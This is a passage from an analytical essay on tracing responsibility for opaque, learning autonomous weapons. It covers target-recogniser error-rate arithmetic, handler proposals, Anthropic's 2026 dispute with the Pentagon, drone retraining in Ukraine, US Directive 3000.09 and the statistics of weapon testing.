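The probability that an alarm is a tank is therefore 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16. The manufacturer could truthfully call the recogniser 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. A commander who took this to mean that 95 per cent of the alarms were tanks would be badly wrong.

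She can correct the mistake with simple arithmetic, without knowing anything about neural networks. She can also calculate that, for nine in ten alarms to be correct in this area, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Or she could use the recogniser only where tanks are common, or require a second check. If a second sensor had the same error rates and its errors were independent, both would flag about 90 tanks and 25 other vehicles, so 78 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But a second recogniser trained on the same photographs, like a second Patriot battery, would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

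The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the recogniser is connected to. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human checks the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon that is out of radio range, nobody can stop the attack. So the 495 false alarms could mean extra work for a team of analysts, or 495 attacks on the wrong vehicles.

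The figure of 16 per cent also depends on conditions that can change during a mission:

| Conditions | Tanks marked | Other vehicles marked | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vehicle in 100 is a tank | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 is a tank | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 is a tank | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 is a tank, but dust cuts sensitivity to 70% and raises the false-alarm rate to 15% | 70 | 1,485 | 4.5% |

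If the enemy withdraws most of its tanks, the share of correct alarms can fall from 16 to 2 per cent even though the software performs exactly as it did in the trials. The commander can foresee this if her intelligence is good. Dust is harder to allow for, because the alarms on her screen would look the same as before, and she would have figures to put into the formula only if somebody had tested the recogniser in dust.

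An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. Ratti notes that altering a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, can make a recogniser's performance collapse. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and other intelligence. If it loses communications and has only the camera, it may have to abandon the mission. A designer could apply the same precaution to the tank recogniser by listing the conditions of the trials and having the weapon stop when it detects that one no longer holds.

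### Whether opacity defeats tracing

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about it that matters for knowledge. He thought machine learning could make humans less central to science, because computers construct representations that people may never be able to interpret.

Ratti restates this worry by adapting tracking and tracing to research. A scientific tool must respond to the standards of its field, and at least one scientist must be able to trace how it works. A neural network seems to meet both conditions poorly. For example, a program may sort medical images into "cancer" and "not cancer" using non-medical information that somebody accidentally left in them.

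Ratti replies that the damage depends on what people want from the tool. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops cannot do so with a model they cannot interpret. But if they want to sort tumours into types, they can check the model's classifications against clinical and laboratory measurements. Opacity also affects only part of the system. People still choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, including whether to worry more about missed tumours or false alarms, and others can examine those choices.

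Ratti's argument is about science, but much of it also applies to weapons. A tank recogniser only has to classify, and the staff of a test range know which vehicles are tanks. The 2018 tracing condition also supports this reply, since clause (a) does not require anyone to know how the system works internally. Someone could satisfy that clause by knowing how the recogniser behaves and the limits of the evidence, but not by knowing only the headline figures, which do not show what the weapon might do outside the test range.

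If the drone destroyed a school bus by mistake, the army could tell the families which person had approved the recogniser, what error rate that person had accepted and why. It might still never be able to explain why the software marked the bus as a target. The tracing condition does not require that explanation, but the families could reasonably want it, and engineers would need it to be sure they had fixed the fault.

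### Tested reliability, as with drugs

Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could use it responsibly because they knew from long experience what it does, at what dose and to whom. If those doctors were not irresponsible, it is hard to see why a commander would be irresponsible for using a target recogniser without knowing how it works.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) similarly argues that people have grounds to consider an opaque military system capable and reliable if it works as intended in a great variety of tests. We also trust other people without being able to see how their minds reach decisions.

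This seems right as far as it goes, and it is a good answer to the view that a commander must be able to read the network. But tests are a better guide to how a medicine will perform than to how a weapon will. The patients in a good drug trial resemble the patients who will take the drug, and a headache does not change in response to the results. An enemy who learns what feature the recogniser looks for will hide it, or put it on a lorry to mislead the recogniser.

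Wood points out that a system could find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them very reliably without ever taking nearby civilians into account. A system that held back when civilians might be present would strike less reliably but could be more ethical. So even a recogniser that never mistook a bus for a tank would satisfy only a small part of the tracking condition, because it would not respond to the presence of civilians near the tank.

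### Practised judgement

Wood and Rebera think tests and rules need support from well-trained human judgement. By default, they say, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should first consider a more predictable one, or ask whether her subordinates can take on some of the work. She should not use the opaque system unless she has at least a minimal understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be, because without that she cannot set sensible limits on where and for how long to use it.

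Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that runs out. A commander who can handle the present threats, but expects that a second front would overload her, might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think about decisions that need a human. They also suggest a rough check. If a meter measured her remaining judgement from 100 down to 0, someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day close to 0, since otherwise they delegated more than they needed to.

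The default of not using the system is sensible, and it gives the commander a reason to justify each use. The meter is less convincing, because a commander who ends the day near zero has no reserve for when the opaque system does something unexpected, and tired people often misjudge how tired they are. Wood and Rebera partly deal with this by asking superiors to withhold such systems from officers who lack the judgement to use them. That would also move some of the responsibility to any superior who gave the system to an unsuitable officer.

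### Humans as handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers think of themselves as "handlers" of opaque systems, like the handler of a combat dog. She cannot see into the dog's mind, but she knows from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave, and it is her job to decide when to take off the leash.

Handlers would take part in every stage of a system's life:

- During training, they would learn what data the system uses and what mistakes it makes, and would actively try to trick or break it.
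- In the field, they would decide whether using it was lawful, and halt a strike that put too many civilians at risk.
- Afterwards, they would help technicians to find faults and have a say in any retraining.

A handler might spend weeks showing the tank recogniser tractors, cranes, burnt-out lorries and tanks under nets. She would learn much more about its limits than an officer who received it with only a manual. This is the most useful part of the proposal because it gives an army a way to prepare someone to meet the tracing condition.

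It is unclear whether familiarity would make her good at predicting the recogniser's mistakes. Wood argues that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but he concedes in a note that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what the animals will do. Trusting a weapon more without being better at predicting its behaviour would be dangerous. To develop reliable instincts, people also need to find out when they were wrong. The handler gets that feedback on a test range, but after a strike far behind enemy lines she may never learn what the drone hit.

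Devitt's chapter distinguishes "animal" from "reflective" knowledge. A fighter pilot who knows how to evade detection but can't explain how has animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge includes understanding why one's belief is justified. Devitt would let a system navigate without reflective knowledge, but would require it before the system targets anyone. A handler's gut feeling is closer to animal knowledge. It could be a good reason to call off a strike, since heeding a false worry usually does little harm, but it is a poor reason to go ahead with one. An army could measure how good these feelings are by asking handlers to predict the recogniser's answers to new pictures, then comparing their accuracy with that of people who had only read the test results.

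Wood recognises that the comparison with dogs has limits. A dog makes mistakes out of fear or frenzy, whereas software fails because of programming errors, electronic interference or training data that an enemy has tampered with. One dog's mistake is usually confined to that dog, but hundreds of drones may run the same recogniser and make the same mistake. Soldiers can also become too attached to robots. Wood mentions one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot.

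He also goes too far when he says that the handler is responsible for what the system does. If an enemy had secretly tampered with the training data, even an excellent handler might have had no way of knowing. Holding her responsible anyway would make her a moral crumple zone, despite her training. Giving handlers the authority to refuse a strike and a say in retraining reduces this danger, but they should answer only for mistakes they could have anticipated. Their familiarity with the system can also become outdated when the software changes.

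### What explanation tools add

Explanation tools are meant to make an opaque system's outputs understandable, for example by highlighting the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. They are probably most useful before a weapon reaches the field, when engineers have time to notice that a program is relying on the snow in a picture rather than the animal. Wood and Rebera say explanations can also help a commander decide what limits to set. Wood thinks they could make a familiar system more predictable for its handler, too.

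But an operator cannot learn from an explanation of one alarm how often such alarms are wrong. Suppose the tool highlights the long arm of a crane lorry, which the recogniser has taken for a gun. The operator may see that it is a crane, or the highlighting may convince her that it is a gun. In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, if highlighting led operators to accept one more in every ten false alarms, they would approve about 50 more attacks on the wrong vehicles, and might feel better informed while doing so.

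Wood argues that explainable systems can be just as opaque in practice as systems without explanations. Misleading explanations may also destroy trust that a system without explanations would have kept, and explanations could give handlers a false sense of security that dulls their instincts. Wood acknowledges that these are arguments, not measurements, and says that only thorough research on actual teams, with and without explanations, can settle the matter. Such research should count separately how often explanations help operators reject false alarms and how often they lead operators to accept one.

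### A developer's warning about its own models

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly declared its own opaque system, Claude, unfit for autonomous weapons. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, had demanded "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He acknowledged that such weapons might one day prove critical for defence, and said the department had not accepted the company's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

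Refusing was risky for the company, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That makes the warning more credible than one that carried no risk. But a reputation for caution can be good for business, and TechCentral.ie reported that Claude surged in popularity among consumers.

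Within a week the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reported her finding that the government wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance", and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.
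- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry association that criticises the ruling, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion.

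In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had prepared to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

The opacity of AI models came up in both cases, though neither ruling depended on whether Claude was reliable enough for a weapon. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. At the appeals court, one judge called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

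The government's argument is hard to reconcile with its demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The department could consistently trust Claude in ordinary work while worrying about hidden behaviour that tests had missed. But such behaviour is much more dangerous in a weapon that nobody supervises, so the argument supports Amodei's caution about those weapons. The department's best reply is that the military, not a supplier, should decide when a system is reliable enough. Its own directive on autonomous weapons requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, though Wood notes that it does not explain how they should get it.

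Amodei's statement makes tracing easier in one respect. In the earlier example of programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who do not, the programmers never pass on what they know. Here the developer shared what it knew publicly, so no officer who put Claude in charge of an autonomous weapon could claim that nobody had warned them. Anthropic also tried to prevent the use it considered unsafe, whereas Sparrow's imagined programmers warn the buyer but sell the weapon anyway.

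But "not reliable enough" is much less informative than the figures for the tank recogniser. The statement gives no error rates, tasks or conditions, so a commander could not work out from it when a model would fail or how much it would have to improve. It also concerns frontier models such as Claude, and a narrow recogniser that an army had tested thoroughly might be more reliable at its one task, or less. The refusal also covers only one company's products. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, and the department would still have to find out what any replacement could do and the limits of the evidence for it.

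## Weapons that keep learning after deployment

Knowing a tank recogniser's error rates helps a commander only while those rates describe the software in her drones. If engineers retrain the recogniser on new photographs, she needs new figures. If a drone could change its own software in flight, earlier trials might no longer describe it. People use "learning" for both of these changes and for the training that engineers finish before anyone uses the weapon, but the three affect the tracing condition very differently.

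### Before, between and during missions

When all the training happens before deployment, engineers freeze the model, and the drone always gives the same picture the same score. With periodic updates, the developer retrains the model on new data and sends out a new version, which stays frozen until the next one. A weapon that learned during a mission would change its own model based on what its sensors detected or how its attacks turned out, much as Matthias's Mars rover changed how it chose routes.

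| When the weapon learns | When people's understanding goes out of date | Who could renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Only before fielding | When the enemy, the terrain or the civilian traffic changes | Testers and intelligence staff, by checking the frozen model against current conditions |
| In updates from the developer | With every new version, and whenever conditions change | The developer and testers, if they test each version before units install it and tell them what changed |
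| During a mission | Possibly minutes after launch | An operator, if the drone reports its changes over a working link; otherwise nobody until it returns |

A frozen model can become dangerous as the world changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a British system in the Falklands War classified an incoming Argentine Exocet missile as friendly because France, an ally, used Exocets. The story is probably garbled, because they name the system as Goalkeeper, which the Royal Navy adopted only after that war. But the danger is real, especially in a war like Ukraine's, where the technology changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

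Learning during a mission would also make it harder to investigate mistakes. Wood and Rebera point out that if a system can rewrite its program while operating, people may be unable to establish afterwards what code it was running. A log of every change would help, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys its log unless it has already transmitted it. Even a complete log would come too late to help anyone understand the weapon before the attack.

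### Retraining in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys such as inflatable tanks, and Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their target-recognition models on new footage to keep up. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, reported this in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). Ukrainian firms prefer small models, partly because these are quick to retrain. The firms have also saved time by starting from publicly available models (Breaking Defense, 2025).

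Developers have plenty of material for retraining their models. In March 2026 Ukraine gave allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage, and it adds over five terabytes a day, according to the German broadcaster DW. New technology can go from an idea to a real-world test within weeks, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. Russian companies with both civilian and military customers also retrain their models continuously, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

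It is harder to find out how fast any particular weapon changes. UNITED24 Media reports that software updates for the TFL-1, a guidance module for small attack drones, take minutes to install, but this does not include the time for retraining or testing. The clearest figures on retraining concern equipment that does not attack anything:

- Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, needs about a week of recordings to learn a new type. Its engineers then upgrade all the stations remotely.
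- The US Navy cut the time for updating the recognisers on its underwater drones from six months to a few days, and used the new method in an exercise in autumn 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.
- In 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal for software that would let its mine-hunting drones learn to recognise new mines in days, as Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reported.

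No comparable figure seems to be public for a Ukrainian attack drone. But a cycle of about a week is plausible, because CSIS says recognising sounds takes nearly the same techniques as recognising objects in video.

Public sources also do not seem to confirm that any fielded weapon learns during a mission. CSIS mentions machine learning that lets a system "learn from each operation", but it is describing the technology in general, and it reports that Ukraine had so far fielded only basic recognition and tracking. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that drones with machine learning could not adapt to battlefield conditions without human fine-tuning. Both assessments date from the first half of 2025, and an army that had such a weapon might keep it secret.

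Most of these drones are not autonomous weapon systems either. A pilot still has to select the target and lock on to it before the software takes over the final approach, according to the Kyiv Independent. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. It also reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed a test two years earlier in which ten drones, programmed to destroy everything they encountered, killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut.

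### A drone that changes in two weeks

A hypothetical drone searches roads beyond radio range and attacks any vehicle it classifies as military. The table covers three people over 20 days.

| Date | What happens | Approving officer | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | In trials, the recogniser finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of civilian ones. | Knows both rates and approves the drone for roads with civilian traffic | Reads both rates in the approval | Spends a day learning to use the drone |
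| 10 March | The enemy has begun hiding vehicles under nets, and the recogniser now finds only 60%. | Has heard nothing | Knows that the drones are missing targets | Sees more drones return without attacking |
| 14 March | The developer retrains it on footage from the front. It finds 90% again, but now wrongly marks 8% of civilian vehicles, which nobody has measured. | Still believes 2% | Knows that the new version finds hidden vehicles, and assumes 2% | Installs the update and sees a new version number |
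| 20 March | Video from another drone shows burnt-out farm lorries. | Learns about the update | Learns that something is wrong | Learns that the drone attacked farmers |

The error rate rose because the footage showed many army lorries under nets and few farm lorries under tarpaulins, so the recogniser learned to treat a covered vehicle as a military one. Suppose the area has 50 military vehicles and 400 civilian ones. By 10 March the old version would mark 30 of the military vehicles and 8 of the civilian ones, while the new version marks 45 and 32. The army gets the improvement it asked for, with 15 more military vehicles marked, but it does not know that the new version also marks 24 more civilian ones.

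On 1 March the approving officer clearly met clause (a) of the tracing condition, which requires an understanding of what the weapon can do. By 14 March his figures were wrong, but nobody had told him about the update, so he had no reason to check them. The commander knew the software had changed, so she could have asked whether anyone had tested the new version on civilian vehicles. Even if nobody could answer, she would have learned that she no longer knew the error rate, which was reason enough to keep the drone away from civilian traffic.

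The operator could have learned almost nothing from a version number. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. That may be enough time to learn the controls, but hardly enough to learn how a recogniser fails, which an update can change.

The developer may not catch the problem, because they may never have looked through the footage. In Ukraine, companies send their code to a secure platform, where the training takes place. They can use the data but "cannot copy or extract" it, according to a defence ministry official quoted by UNITED24 Media. In September 2026, British companies gained access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform with more than five million labelled battlefield frames, but they cannot download the data either. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) adds that Ukraine releases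 the data on a delay to protect its troops.

These precautions are sensible, but they divide the knowledge that tracing requires. The people who run the platform may know that the footage contains few farm lorries, while the developer knows only how the model scored. On another Ukrainian platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, companies train, test and validate their own models, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. If the test footage also had few farm lorries, the drone in the example would still pass its tests.

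### When the new version is better

Suppose instead that retraining had cut the share of civilian vehicles that the drone wrongly marks from 2 to 1 per cent. In the same area, the new version would mark 45 military vehicles and 4 civilian ones. Retraining would have improved tracking, because the drone would be better at both parts of its task, but it would have weakened tracing, because the approving officer's figures would still be out of date.

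Retraining often improves recognition. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, says that real combat data makes target recognition significantly more accurate, though the ministry is promoting its own platform. The founder of The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's drones hit their targets 80 per cent of the time with his products, up from 20 per cent. But a pilot had chosen those targets, so the figures do not measure how often a drone choosing its own targets would pick a civilian vehicle.

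An army that keeps using the old version while it tests the new one may therefore kill more civilians in the meantime, in this example the occupants of 8 vehicles rather than 4. But until somebody tests the new version, nobody can tell whether it wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles or 8 per cent.

The two conditions also conflict less than they seem to. Tracking has to be demonstrable, so an improvement does not count towards it until someone has measured it. The test that demonstrates the improvement would also give the officers their new figures. Until then, the commander could use the new version only on roads with no civilian traffic, and use neither version on other roads if she can do without them there.

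### Freezing, limiting and re-approving

Learning may undermine tracing because a weapon that learns may change after the last person has examined it, so nobody may understand it when it attacks. This argument is strong against learning during a mission but much weaker against updates, because engineers can hold back a new version and test it before anyone launches the weapon.

An army could freeze the model before each mission. It would lose little by doing so at present, since no fielded weapon is known to learn in flight. But a model frozen for months would be unable to recognise new decoys, and the share of military vehicles it finds could fall, as it did on 10 March.

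Another option is to limit what the weapon may change as it learns. For example, a drone could learn to compensate for wind or a damaged propeller while its list of targets and the score it needs before attacking stay fixed. Engineers would have to keep the two parts of the software separate, because in a single network the same learned numbers may affect both steering and recognition. A designer could also let the drone become less likely to attack during a mission, but never more likely. The enemy might exploit this by teaching the drone to ignore tanks, but that would be a military failure rather than a danger to civilians.

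Armies will still want updates, so they need a rule for when a new version requires fresh approval. In the example, the rule might be that anyone who wants to use a version that wrongly marks more than 3 per cent of civilian vehicles must go back to the approving officer. Such a rule can fail in several ways:

- If the rule only limits how much each version may differ from the last, small changes can add up. Six updates that each add half a percentage point would take the rate from 2 to 5 per cent, so the comparison should be with the version that the officer approved.
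- An overall rate can hide a shift between kinds of mistake. The recogniser might stop confusing tractors with tanks and start confusing ambulances with them.
- The test pictures may lack whatever has changed. The Ukrainian team behind Avengers keeps a separate set of test images that includes tanks in bushes and under nets. To protect farmers, a test set would also need farm lorries under tarpaulins.
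- The test may be too small. With 200 pictures of civilian vehicles, a rise from 2 to 8 per cent would be obvious, because the expected number of mistakes would go from 4 to 16. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent would add only two mistakes, which could easily be chance, and detecting it reliably would take well over a thousand pictures.

A computer can work through a thousand labelled pictures in minutes, so a retest need not take long if somebody has already collected them. Finding recent pictures of civilian vehicles near the front will probably take longer, and armies have less reason to collect them than pictures of tanks.

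### Permitting a weapon to learn

Even if nobody understands what a weapon has become, one could still trace responsibility to the person who let it learn. A commander who launches a weapon that she knows may change unpredictably can hardly complain that it surprised her. She is like a drunk driver who chose to drink, or a person who relied on a coin toss.

But knowingly accepting unpredictability does not make someone responsible for every result. The drunk driver is responsible for hitting a pedestrian because the risk of such accidents is what makes drunk driving dangerous. If a bridge with a hidden crack collapses under her car, and would have collapsed under a sober driver too, she is not responsible. A commander who permits unlimited learning, unlike the person with the coin, knows neither the possible results nor their odds.

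The commander's ignorance does not excuse her completely. She knows that the drone might learn to mistake civilians for soldiers, so launching it near a village without any limits would be reckless, and she would be responsible if it attacked the villagers. But suppose its designers had set it to learn from the number of vehicles it destroyed, and it learned to wait beside a burning lorry for the rescuers to arrive. The commander may have been unable to foresee this. The designers are more likely to have been able to, because they chose what the drone would learn from.

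The comparison with drinking also makes letting a weapon keep learning look worse than it often is. Drinking before driving is nearly always wrong, but an officer may permit updates because the old version is killing civilians. If she had each version tested and one still attacked a bus, she would have to explain her decision to the victims' families, but she might not deserve blame.

Accepting the risk also cannot replace the understanding that clause (a) requires. If it were enough to know that a weapon might do something unforeseeable, anyone could meet the clause for any weapon, and it would be easiest to meet for the weapons they understood least. A weapon must be permitted to learn only within limits that somebody has tested. If a commander lets a drone learn only how to fly in high winds, she knows roughly what she has permitted. If the learning then altered the recogniser and the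 drone attacked a bus, responsibility would trace first to the engineers who had assured her that this could not happen.

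## Legal weapon reviews and testing before use

If a weapon may learn only within tested limits, somebody has to run the tests and tell the commander the results. Armed forces already have two procedures that could do this. In a legal weapon review, lawyers check whether the force could use a new weapon lawfully. In test and evaluation, engineers and soldiers measure what the weapon does and how often it fails. Together, these procedures could enable a commander to understand her weapon, as the tracing condition requires, but only if the reviewers ask the right questions and she learns the answers.

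### What Article 36 asks

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36, after which the NGO is named, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol binds more than 170 states. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, although the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974.

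Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider its normal, intended use and do not have to foresee every possible misuse. For an autonomous weapon, the answer often depends on where it is used. Reviewers might approve sensor-fused shells for open desert but not for a town. A review is therefore most useful when it states the conditions under which the weapon is lawful.

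Only about 20 states are publicly known to review new weapons routinely. Others may do so without disclosing it, because the protocol does not require states to publish their findings, and they rarely do.

Article 36 also places its duty on the state, not on any particular person. A lawyer can find a weapon lawful without asking who will be accountable for what it does. Even a thorough review therefore contributes mainly to clause (a) of the tracing condition, which concerns understanding the weapon.

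### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is much more detailed. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ...". It does not prohibit any particular type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on development.

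Most autonomous weapons need two approvals, each from three senior officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, but the third official is different each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
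| Human judgement | The design makes it possible. | Demonstrations confirm it, using the actual training and controls. |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests. | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action. |
| Failures | The design minimises them. | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the surroundings, the data and the use. |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed a review. |

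The radar-hunting munition from the earlier example would need both approvals. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. A list of radar types does not count as a specific group.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior approvals. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. Patriot would probably fall under this second exemption, but the rules on testing and training would still apply to it.

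Some exemptions depend on how soldiers use the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone could arguably run a whole mission by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If an army removed that step, the drone would become an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to do this without the senior approvals.

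The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, one provision requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and to give the reasons and expected duration.

### Retesting, training and controls

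Tests must cover software as well as hardware, and must include an enemy who adapts. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Quick reprogramming makes faults easier to correct but also easier to introduce, as in the hypothetical case where retraining taught the drone to attack farm lorries.

After the initial operational tests, engineers must test further changes to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A new senior review is required only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". In the drone example, the share of civilian vehicles wrongly marked rose from 2 to 8 per cent. That would surely count as a substantial difference,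 but testers would know about it only if they had measured the rate for civilian vehicles, which they would have done only if they regarded it as a critical safety feature.

Controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and give feedback on what the weapon is doing. The military services must certify that operators have completed the necessary training, and must make sure that operators and commanders understand the limitations of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions. This is close to clause (a), and it requires more than the 2018 tracing condition because it covers the people who use the weapon.

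The directive aims to reduce attacks on unintended targets to "acceptable levels" and makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Like the tracking condition, however, it sets no threshold itself.

### A late revision and a smaller testing office

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version appears to be public.

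The presidential order directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to test systems rigorously. These two aims may conflict. The order gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

Much of the directive relies on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which approves test plans for major weapons, sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and decides when certain changes need more tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

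The military services run many tests, so a smaller independent testing office does not necessarily mean fewer trials. But a service that wants a new weapon has a reason to judge it leniently, and the office's staff are there to catch that. If engineers retrain a recogniser every few weeks, someone must also decide each time whether the change needs more testing.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the office to do more. Its draft defence bill, finished in June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law and make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The office would find this hard to do well with a third of the money.

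### What 300 successful trials can prove

Even a well-funded office can prove only a limited amount through testing. A weapon that fails in 1 per cent of attacks has about a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 independent trials without failing. So if testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

The general rule is easy to remember:

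**highest failure rate that the trials cannot rule out ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure**

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they cannot rule out | Failures this would mean in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower, since a weapon that never fails would also pass every trial. But a commander who hears that the weapon "passed every test" should know that 300 perfect trials are compatible with ten failures in her next thousand attacks. If the weapon fails once during testing, it takes about 475 trials rather than 300 to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent.

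Expensive weapons make large numbers of trials unrealistic. If each flight of the radar-hunting munition cost $50,000, then 3,000 flights would cost $150 million.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers fly the munition 30 times over each of ten layouts of radars, and the layout alone determines whether it fails. After the first flight over each layout, they learn nothing new from the other 29. They have in effect run only ten trials, which can rule out only a failure rate above about 26 per cent.

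The test conditions matter as much as the number of test flights. The presidential order defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including unintended ones. Three hundred flights on dry days measure reliability only on dry days. If the testers divide the same 300 flights equally between dry days, dust, rain and jamming, 75 flights without a failure in each condition can rule out only failure rates above about 4 per cent. To rule out failure rates above 1 per cent in all four conditions, they would need 1,200 flights, and testing combinations such as dust with jamming would require more.

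Time also limits flight testing. At 20 flights a day, 300 flights take 15 days, which is longer than the week or so that some engineers need to retrain a recogniser. The directive requires testers to use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. A simulator can run 30,000 attacks overnight, but unless its simulated dust affects the sensor as real dust does, the extra runs only make testers more confident in a wrong result.

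Testers can also deliberately try to make the weapon fail, by parking farm lorries under tarpaulins or imitating a military radar. They cannot use these trials to estimate how often it will fail in war, because they chose hard cases. But a commander can learn more from the trials than from a failure rate such as "no more than 1 per cent", which does not show where she needs to be careful. If she learns that the munition attacks a certain kind of airport radar, she can keep it away from airports.

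### Where the findings go

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. They found that American policy, as set out in the 2012 version of the directive, focused on design, verification and testing.

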